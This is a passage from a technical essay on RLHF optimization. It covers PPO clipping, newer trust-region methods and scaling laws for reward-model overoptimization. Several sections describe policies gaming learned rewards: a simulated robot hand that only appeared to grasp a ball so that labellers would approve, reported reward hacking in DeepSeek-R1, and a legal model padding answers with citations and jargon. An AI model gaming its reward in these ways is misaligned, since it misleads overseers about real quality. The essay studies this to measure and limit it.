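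The TRPO bound controls only the sampling-shift error. The theorem takes the reward function as given, which suited the paper's experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, the theorem's J is the expected *proxy* reward, so overoptimization can occur even when J is guaranteed never to fall.

### Why PPO clipping is not a formal trust region

TRPO needs second-order information about the KL constraint, which is expensive to compute for large networks. PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far. For each sampled token it maximises

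min( w · A, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where the clip function replaces any w below 0.8 with 0.8 and any w above 1.2 with 1.2. (The width of 0.2 is a common choice.) Take a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10. Its term rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat after that, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. With a negative advantage the term is flat below 0.08. The minimum keeps the gradient alive for tokens that have gone the wrong way: if the good token has dropped to 0.05, its term still slopes upwards and training can bring it back.

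A token can still move after its objective goes flat, though, because all tokens share the network's parameters and the gradients of other tokens can push it further out. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that this happens whenever the overall gradient points the same way as the clipped token's own. In a count over a million samples from standard reinforcement-learning tasks, the condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Ratios rose above 4 on almost all the tasks, even though the clip was at 1.2.

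Keeping w within the range would not be enough either, because w concerns only the sampled token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first is sampled. If an update leaves the first probability unchanged but cuts the third to one in a million and gives the difference to the second, w is exactly 1, while the KL from the old policy to the new one is 2.9 nats. The KL grows without limit as the third probability goes to zero, as Wang and colleagues also proved.

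*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, and that a policy can step arbitrarily far beyond the clip range and fail to return. The paper adds that a different theory, mirror learning, does give clipping some guarantees of improvement and convergence, though not a maximum distance.

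### What sets the size of an update

On the first gradient step of a batch, every w is 1 (apart from numerical differences between software), so the clip has no effect and the learning rate mostly determines how far the policy moves. Clipping starts to matter on later steps. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical configuration, with a learning rate of one millionth and eight gradient steps per batch of 1,024 responses.

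Cai and colleagues also show that for small movements, most common divergences are proportional to the average of (w − 1)². For KL the factor is one half. If one gradient step changes the ratios by 1%, the KL is about 0.00005 nats per token. Eight such steps in the same direction change the ratios by about 8% and raise the KL to 0.0032 nats, 64 times as much. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps per batch can therefore roughly quadruple the KL of an update, until clipping starts to slow the growth. Training for more epochs on the same batch has the same effect because it adds gradient steps.

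The number of steps also changes which tokens the policy learns from. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses this to explain two findings that seem to conflict. One group of researchers reported gains from training only on tokens where the model was uncertain, while another found that unlikely tokens, which are often the same ones, destabilised training. The first group took 16 gradient steps per batch and the second took 2. Unlikely tokens still dominate the gradient after two steps, but their ratios spread out fastest, so after many steps the clip removes most of them and more likely tokens dominate. The paper's method sets a separate clip range for each group of tokens according to how widely its ratios vary, and it beat two fixed-range methods, DAPO and CISPO, on mathematics, table questions and logic puzzles.

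A narrow clip range allows only small updates, but with a wide one the policy can drift to where the old samples no longer represent it. Tan and colleagues separated these two effects by running PPO with a moderate range and then multiplying the resulting parameter change by a constant. Compared with heavily tuned ordinary PPO, constants other than 1 improved performance by 5–10% on two of three sets of control and game tasks, with no gain on the third.

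### Newer limits for language models

A fixed limit on the probability ratio works poorly for language models because their vocabularies contain many rare tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes DPPO, which instead limits the change in the sampled token's probability. The table compares the probabilities at which each rule starts to block further movement, using a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 for PPO and a limit of 0.15 for DPPO.

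| Old probability | PPO blocks movement outside | DPPO blocks movement outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0 to 0.151 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |

PPO holds the rare token almost still while letting the common one lose a fifth of its probability.

The same paper may have the clearest evidence of what step limits guard against. The researchers trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should reach 100%. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, so there was no reward model to exploit. Methods with no limit on movement collapsed even at the tiny learning rates usual for language models. The software that writes responses and the software that computes gradients assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters, and this mismatch grew until training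 failed. Limits measured from the gradient software's probabilities also failed, but DPPO, which measures from the probabilities that produced the samples, stayed stable. The damage came from at most 0.5% of the updates, those that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 because its answer had scored below average. Blocking only those updates prevented the collapse.

DPPO drops the gradient of a token that has moved too far. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces this cut-off with a weight that shrinks as the token nears the limit, reaches zero there and turns negative beyond it, which pulls the token back. The new method, DRPO, matched or beat the best accuracy of the alternatives in all six settings tested. Training with no limit did well in some of these settings but lost accuracy in three, falling from 25% to 17% in the worst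 case. Applying the new weight only to tokens beyond the limit worked about as well as applying it to all tokens, so most of the benefit seems to come from pulling those tokens back.

Cai and colleagues treat PPO's clip as a limit on a one-sample estimate of total variation, then vary the divergence and how they estimate it. Their baseline is GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with the average of several responses to the same prompt. The best combination limits each token's contribution to the KL, weighted by its probability under the old policy. It averaged 41.5 on four mathematics benchmarks and 59.7 on four programming benchmarks, compared with 27.7 and 52.4 for GRPO and 39.0 and 53.8 for DPPO.

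In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) vary the clipping range according to how rare success is. If only one of eight answers to a prompt is correct, it gets the widest upper limit, and the limit narrows as more of the eight are correct. This is based on the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which a response's probability grows exponentially with its advantage, so the probability of a rare success should move further. A small reasoning model trained this way solved 44.0% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 41.3% with a fixed range.

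Nearly all of these results come from tasks with checkable answers, where the reward-model term is close to zero. They are good evidence that the sampling error matters and that better limits reduce it. With a learned reward, a better limit mostly speeds up progress on the proxy. In two RLHF experiments, DPPO raised the reward model's score faster than GRPO and to a higher final level. One of the resulting models also reached an 80.9% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, so at least some of the improvement carried over to a different evaluator.

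Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) got more mixed results in *OR Else*, which tested a smoother alternative to clipping on a one-billion-parameter model with a frozen reward model. The change raised PPO's mean final reward score from 0.195 to 0.500 but lowered GRPO's slightly, from 0.488 to 0.457. With three runs per method, the GRPO difference could easily be chance. The smoother objective also did not consistently reduce how far the GRPO policies moved from the ones that generated the samples. The scores come from the reward model used in training, so they don't measure whether people would prefer the answers.

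### Small updates can still add up

Each new batch resets every ratio to 1, however far the policy has moved from the reference. A hundred updates of 0.01 nats each can therefore take the policy about 100 nats from the reference if they all point in the same direction, but only about 1 nat if their directions are unrelated.

A fixed reward model tends to push the policy in a consistent direction, so a limit has to allow for the larger figure. A per-update limit that could by itself guarantee a total KL of at most K nats over n updates would have to be about K/n². For a budget of 10 nats, that is 0.001 nats per update over 100 updates, and 0.00001 over 1,000. These figures rely on the small-step approximation and are only rough at such distances. A limit tight enough for a long run would make each update almost useless, so anyone who wants to bound the total has to measure it directly.

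### Shorter steps cannot repair a frozen reward model

To see what happens when training does everything right except check the reward, let the outdated model 2x be the proxy reward and the objective 2x − x² the true one. A trust-region method that uses only the proxy builds a new surrogate of it at every point. Because the proxy is a straight line, each surrogate is exact and the acceptance ratio ρ is 1 everywhere, so a standard rule would keep enlarging the radius.

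When ρ is measured against the true reward, though, it is negative for every step from x = 1, however short. New samples from the current policy restore the agreement at the centre that convergence theory requires, but only for the proxy reward. They don't change the gap between the proxy's slope and the true slope, which is 2 at x = 1 regardless of the size of the next step.

However, a step can be useful without exact agreement. By Carter's condition, a frozen reward model can pass a threshold of 0.25 as long as its relative gradient error stays below about 75%.

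For a policy there is a more direct way to put this. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(h · proxy reward), for some small h, and rescales the total to one. The mean proxy reward then rises by about h times the variance of the proxy reward, and the mean true reward by about h times the covariance of the two rewards. So for short steps

ρ ≈ covariance(true reward, proxy reward) / variance(proxy reward)

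with both taken over the current policy's own responses. This is the slope of the best straight-line fit of true reward to proxy reward. Its size depends on the units of the true reward, but its sign does not.

In the example of the South African president, where the reward model overrated a padded answer, the slope falls from 0.47 under the reference policy to 0.17 at the optimum for β = 1 and −0.50 at the optimum for β = 0.25. It falls because the mix of answers changes, while each answer's score stays fixed. Under the reference policy, most of the variation in score is between the outdated name and the correct one, which the reward model ranks correctly. By β = 0.25, nearly all of it is between the correct answer and its padded version, which the reward model ranks incorrectly. A crude reward model can therefore be good enough as long as higher scores go with better answers among those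 the policy currently writes, but neither TRPO nor PPO measures whether they do.

### When the two limits conflict

Most RLHF recipes combine a step limit around the current policy with a penalty for distance from the reference policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that the two interfere with each other. The policy has to stay close to both its latest version and the reference, and as these move apart, fewer policies are close to both. Some excellent policies may lie outside this overlap. "Overlap" is a loose description, since the penalty discourages distance without forbidding it, but the penalty does grow as training goes on.

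Their remedy puts both distances into one penalty:

β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

Here π₀ is the reference policy, π_t is the current policy, and α sets the balance between them. The sum acts like a single KL penalty measured from a blend of the two policies, which gives each response a probability proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). As the current policy improves, the blend moves part of the way with it.

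He and colleagues first added the double penalty to PPO. On a test of helpfulness, with the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct as judge, answers from ordinary PPO beat the starting model's 80.87% of the time. The double penalty raised this to 88.40% without clipping and 90.37% with it. They then turned the objective into a simpler method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), which trains the policy to imitate its own responses. Each response gets the weight

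(π₀ / π_t)^α · exp(A / β)

up to a maximum, so a response counts for more if it scored well and if the reference policy also found it likely.

DAR beat the starting model 92.42% of the time on average across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 85.15% for GRPO. Qwen2-72B-Instruct supplied the rewards and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results, so the gain isn't just closer agreement with the scorer used in training. The advantage was smaller with a conventional reward model trained on human preferences. In that setting, DAR won 54.17% of length-controlled comparisons with its starting model, compared with 50.50% for GRPO and 52.25% for RLOO, another online method. DAR also achieved more reward for a given KL in the paper's plots, but its KL was measured from the blend, which moves with the policy, so the plots don't show that DAR drifted less from the reference.

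The blend affects how quickly the policy moves more than where it ends up. If the reward stays fixed and every update reaches its exact optimum, repeated updates settle at π₀ · exp(r/(αβ)) / Z, where r is the proxy reward. This is the solution to the ordinary objective with a KL coefficient of αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values that He and colleagues use in their tests, that coefficient is 0.005, though real runs will match this only roughly because DAR rescales advantages and caps the weights. At α = 0 the policy never settles, because each update multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again and moves the policy further towards whatever scores highest. When He and colleagues tried α = 0, the policy wrote needlessly long answers, and 8% of them never reached an end-of-text marker.

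## How far have policies moved before true quality fell?

In most experiments that push a policy hard enough against a learned reward, true quality rises at first and then falls. The distance at which it starts to fall varies widely between experiments, and researchers have rarely measured it with human judgements. Locating the peak takes many human labels, which are expensive, so the most detailed curves come from experiments in which a stronger reward model replaces the human judges.

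### Early evidence from human labels

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, which had less training data than the final one. They varied the KL coefficient so that the policies ended up at different distances from the supervised model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. At larger distances, human preferences fell well short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. The researchers published samples from one of the most heavily optimised policies, which had a KL of 250 nats from the supervised model.

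They also tested ROUGE, an older measure that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When they used ROUGE as the score for best-of-n sampling, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the RLHF policy. The reward model agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the RLHF policy's summaries. An accuracy figure measured at the start of training may therefore no longer hold by the end.

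Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested for the same problem without collecting new labels. It split its comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, then optimised policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used to optimise the policy gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. However, two models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of the policies directly saw large improvements, though smaller ones than the reward model predicted.

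The researchers concluded that an earlier policy from the same project had been over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. It gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the training data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. A single limit on average KL could not have fixed both problems, because a limit tight enough for the sensitive prompts would have held back progress on the rest.

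### An experiment with a model in place of people

To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold reward*, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward, and set aside 10% for testing. On the rest they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

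One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the response with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a reply about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a reply about a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. The gold reward jumps around on a single prompt and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts.

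Those averages followed two formulas closely:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b d)

R is the gain in mean gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL, as before. The constant a reflects how fast the gold reward rises early on, and b reflects how strongly the gains diminish with distance. Each method has its own values of a and b. (The paper calls these constants α and β. They have nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

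Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit, rather than deriving them from theory. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the start. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse.

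Random error in the proxy would not be enough to make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Then among responses with a given proxy reward, the

mean true reward = proxy reward · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so true reward keeps rising for as long as the proxy does. True reward falls only if the reward model also makes errors that get worse as the policy leaves the training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer it saw, and go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think errors like this are mostly responsible for the b term, while noise lowers a. If they are right, limiting how far the policy moves can prevent the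 fall, but it can't recover the share of the gain that is lost to noise from the first step.

### Where the curve peaks

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1), with height b · d*

For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d* = a / 2b, with height a² / 4b

(One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

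Here is the reinforcement-learning curve for a = 1 and b = 0.3. These values are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Distance d | KL, nats | Gold reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.01 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 | 0.22 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 | −0.11 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 | −0.20 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 | −0.30 |

The policy makes 84% of its possible gain in the first 25 nats. The next 81 nats take it to its peak but add only 0.5, and by 786 nats it is no better than when it started.

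Under the reinforcement-learning formula, a policy at c times the peak distance has c(1 − log c) times the peak gain, whatever the values of a and b. A policy that stops at half the peak distance, or a quarter of the KL, keeps 85% of the peak gain. One that goes to twice the peak distance keeps 61%, and one that goes to 2.7 times the distance keeps none. If the formula holds, anyone who has to guess the radius should therefore guess low.

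The location of the peak, however, is extremely sensitive to the ratio of a to b. In the next table, a stays at 1 and b changes slightly.

| b | Gold reward at 9 nats | KL at the peak, nats | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.18 | 403 | 5.0 |
| 0.30 | 2.01 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.35 | 1.85 | 41 | 2.2 |

At 9 nats the curves differ by about 8% either way, which would be hard to detect with noisy human labels, but the KL values at which they peak differ tenfold. Fitting the law early in a run and extrapolating to the peak would need very accurate measurements.

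### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the fall in true quality. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same value of *a* fitted every reward model, while *b* shrank smoothly as the models grew. True quality peaks at exp(*a*/*b* − 1), so a smaller *b* makes the peak higher and moves it further from the starting policy. More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular.

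The size of the policy made little difference to how far it moved before gold reward peaked. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The researchers had expected a more capable policy to exploit the reward model sooner.

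Reinforcement learning uses so much more KL than best-of-n that a limit in nats suited to one method would be wrong for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL. Reinforcement learning at first got less gold reward for the same proxy reward, but it later reached a higher peak.

They ran almost all their experiments with no KL penalty, then repeated one with several values of the penalty coefficient. At any given KL, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised one but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The penalty made policies settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would have. On this evidence, the coefficient affects gold reward only through how far it lets the policy move, so a measured radius could replace the fixed coefficient without loss.

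Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings. PPO's own limit on each update also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, which they could not explain. Lambert takes the opposite view in his textbook, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but requires more training steps. He gives no experiment for this in the passage, so Gao and colleagues' controlled comparison seems the better evidence, though it is only one comparison at one policy size.

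### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some methods train on human comparisons directly. Rearranging the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective gives

reward = β · log(π / π₀) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

so any policy π implies a reward, and one can fit the policy to the comparisons as if it were a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this. In its usual form it never samples from the policy during training, so nothing is searching for responses that an outside reward model overrates.

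True quality still rises and then falls when models are trained with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak constraints, models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The researchers suggest this happens because many policies fit the training comparisons equally well but treat responses outside the dataset differently.

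Size had a clear effect here. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so making it larger improves both. The result therefore fits with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models delay the fall in true quality, although it seems to conflict with the weak effect they found for policy size.

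Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao's formula for reinforcement learning to their win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, did about as well. So it is easy to confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but hard to determine the exact shape of the curve. Formulas that fit the measured range about equally well can differ widely beyond it.

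### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

New evidence from human ratings covers only the very start of the curve. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. For the main test, they reweighted these texts by exp(h · proxy reward), as in the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, rather than training a policy. They then calculated how the average human rating changed as h increased, up to a KL of 0.10 nats.

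For small h, the mean rating rises by h times its covariance with the proxy, as before. In terms of distance, that is

gain ≈ √2 · (correlation between rating and proxy) · (standard deviation of ratings) · d

so quality should at first grow in proportion to d. (Choi and colleagues use the letter d for the KL itself.) With a correlation of 0.5, moving 0.10 nats should raise the average rating by 0.22 standard deviations. The next term in the expansion is proportional to d². If the proxy scores are symmetrically distributed, it is negative when ratings level off among the highest-scoring texts. The two terms together have the same form as Gao's best-of-n formula, and the slope at zero is finite, unlike in the formula for reinforcement learning.

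Choi and colleagues estimated both terms from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. The prediction was consistently more accurate with the second term than without it, so the curve bends measurably within a tenth of a nat. They stress that a negative second term means diminishing gains and does not by itself predict a fall. A policy they trained with DPO achieved about half the gain of ideal reweighting at the same KL, as scored by a separate reward model.

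Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a larger experiment on creative writing. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories. The proxies were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and wrote a verdict, sometimes after long reasoning. At each step the policy wrote pairs of stories, the proxy picked a winner from each pair, and a DPO update trained the policy on those choices.

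The gold rating rose as they weakened the constraint. They measured quality on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The peak gold rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value they tried. The logged KL at those peaks was only 0.06 and 0.89 nats, so these runs probably covered just the rising part of the curve and don't rule out a hump. Raychev and colleagues caution against inferring a safe divergence from these KL figures, which come from smoothed logs.

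True quality did decline in other runs in the study. With a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at around step 460, while a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Gao and colleagues had expected larger policies to peak earlier, but didn't see this. However, steps don't measure how far a policy has moved, and a larger policy may move further per step. With proxies that gave a verdict immediately, larger policies just did better.

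More accurate proxies were not always better to train against. In one comparison, a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs produced a better policy than a later version of itself that agreed on 82.3%. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward is almost unrelated to how good the policy is. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy matters among the best responses, because that is where an optimised policy ends up. This would explain both results. If so, accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how far a policy can safely move.

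In some runs, true quality falls without first improving. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

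The logged KL in that run rose only from 0.0009 to 0.0073. If those figures are total divergences, the policy moved very little for so much damage, and Pinsker's inequality limits the change in accuracy between the two steps to about 8 points. Measured accuracy changed by 17. With only 84 questions, chance could explain some of the difference. The log may also show KL per token, in which case a 300-token answer at 0.0073 nats per token has a total of about 2.2 nats. Safe distances from different papers can be compared only after checking this convention, since it can change the number by a factor of several hundred.

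Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n never does harm when the proxy's only error is a constant offset. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who analyzed methods that select among sampled responses and found that true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A rule that waits for quality to peak would fail in the last two cases, but one that checks true reward at every step would at least detect the initial fall.

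There are few public measurements for the largest models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training against a helpfulness reward model led to reward hacking and worse performance on complex reasoning, but it does not report how far the policy had moved. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, and leaves human preferences and policy training to future work.

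### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments never contradicted itself, whereas human labellers often disagree. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested whether this difference matters by training policies on three kinds of preference labels. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With GPT-4 labels, they did not fall, which would have misled developers into thinking they could optimise for much longer. When the researchers added variability to the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency, the fall reappeared.

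Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even with perfectly consistent labels, so inconsistent labels can't be the only cause. But inconsistent labels probably make true quality peak at a shorter distance from the initial policy, because a reward model trained on noisy labels is less accurate. If so, a safe distance measured against a synthetic gold reward would be too long for a reward model trained on human labels, which are less consistent.

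The gold model may also share the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues each built their proxies and gold model on the same family of language models. If both models overrate the same kind of response, a policy can exploit the error while the gold reward keeps rising. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line when its gold rating was highest. Readers of more than one story would presumably object, but the gold model compared only one pair at a time. When the researchers had a different judge compare stories from policies trained with the two types of proxy, it preferred the type that the gold model favoured in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

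The gold model also becomes less reliable far from the reference policy, for the same reason the proxy does. In the creative-writing experiment, the gold model matched 79% of the Reddit votes on stories written by people, but nobody has checked how well it matches people's judgements of the optimised policies' stories. So the far end of a synthetic curve mostly shows where two reward models stop agreeing, which could be before or after people would notice a decline.

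Even human labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only looked as if it were grasping a ball. The camera angle fooled labellers into approving. A curve based on their labels would not fall because of an error like this, however many labels a developer collected.

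## Can the safe distance be calculated in advance?

Developers can use theory to bound in advance how much true quality a policy gains or loses within a given distance of the reference policy, but they can't yet predict where that quality will peak. The bounds depend on properties they can measure from the reference policy's own responses, such as how much their quality varies. Predicting the peak would require knowing the learned reward's errors on responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

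### The largest gain possible within K nats

Take a reward that is normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, with standard deviation σ. If a policy stays within K nats of the reference, then however one trains it,

gain in mean reward ≤ σ√(2K)

Aouad and colleagues give a short proof, which is easiest to follow from the KL-penalised objective. By Dymetman's one-line argument, no policy can push that objective above β · log Z, where Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's responses. For a normal reward with mean μ, β · log Z equals μ + σ²/(2β). A policy within K nats pays a penalty of at most βK, so

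gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This inequality holds for every β, regardless of the coefficient used in training, so we can choose the β that minimizes the right-hand side. The minimum is at β = σ/√(2K), where the right-hand side equals σ√(2K).

The limit is two standard deviations at 2 nats, four at 8 nats and ten at 50 nats. If the reward is normally distributed, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective reaches this limit, and best-of-n comes close. With n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, the winning sample averages 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, against a limit of 4.0. This explains why proxy reward rises in proportion to √KL in so many experiments. Comparing the limit with the early-gain formula of Choi and colleagues also shows that, at short distances, a proxy whose correlation with true reward is 0.5 achieves half of the largest possible gain.

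Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same limit for any reward, normal or not, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and notes that no algorithm can exceed it. For somewhat heavier tails, the limit gains an extra term proportional to K. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a soft version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring samples without always taking the top one.

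Mroueh's proof also shows that if the true reward has tails like these, a policy within K nats of the reference policy can lower the average true reward by at most σ√(2K). At 0.02 nats, the largest possible loss is 0.2 standard deviations, which is a useful guarantee. At 10 nats it is 4.5 standard deviations, which would make the average response worse than almost anything the reference policy writes.

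The limit applies to the proxy and the true reward separately, so it doesn't show where the two part ways. For that, one needs to know how the proxy's errors grow. Mroueh considers a proxy whose overestimate grows by at least ω for each nat of movement, and derives

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2K) − ωK′

where σ now describes the proxy and K′ is the KL of the policy that would be ideal for the true reward at the same coefficient. If K and K′ are about equal, the right-hand side has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, and it peaks at K = σ²/(2ω²). With σ = 1, that is 50 nats for ω = 0.1 but 12.5 nats for ω = 0.2. So a developer who knew ω could calculate a rough budget, but measuring ω requires true rewards for a policy that has already moved.

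### How far can M comparisons take a policy?

The σ√(2K) limit keeps growing with the budget, but a reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons can't guide a policy over an unlimited distance. Aouad and colleagues add a limit that depends on the amount of preference data. Their model has a fixed set of responses, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The reward model learns from M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of which prompts will come up later.

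M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM at most will suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so picking one of those gives only average reward. At best, then, the policy picks the winner from about 2pM responses. The highest of m independent normal draws beats the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, so

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

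Past a budget of about log(2pM), extra distance cannot raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM).

The budget, log(pM), grows slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it only from about 6.4 to 12.6 nats. Five hundred times as much data therefore roughly doubles the budget and raises the largest possible gain by about 40%. For the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, the budget would be about 11 nats.

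The number p stands for how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others. If p were 0.01, every budget would shrink by 4.6 nats, to 1.8 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.0 for 300,000. Aouad and colleagues call p stylised and give no way to measure it. In a real reward model, a general sense of what makes a good answer carries over between prompts, rather than a shared list of responses, so it isn't clear what one would count to estimate p.

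Even when p is known, the theory gives the limit only to within a factor of two. To show that a policy can get near the limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons. Picking the best of √(2M) responses takes half as many nats as picking the best of 2M. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the useful budget therefore lies between 6.7 and 13.3 nats.

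The theorem also doesn't predict a decline. In the construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each gold reward given the data, so the policy's mean gold reward always equals its mean proxy reward. Exceeding the budget then brings no benefit but does no harm. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization. The proof doesn't establish this, though it is plausible for real reward models, which can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses. So log(pM) is better understood as the distance beyond which the data can't help than as a distance within which the policy is safe.

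### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

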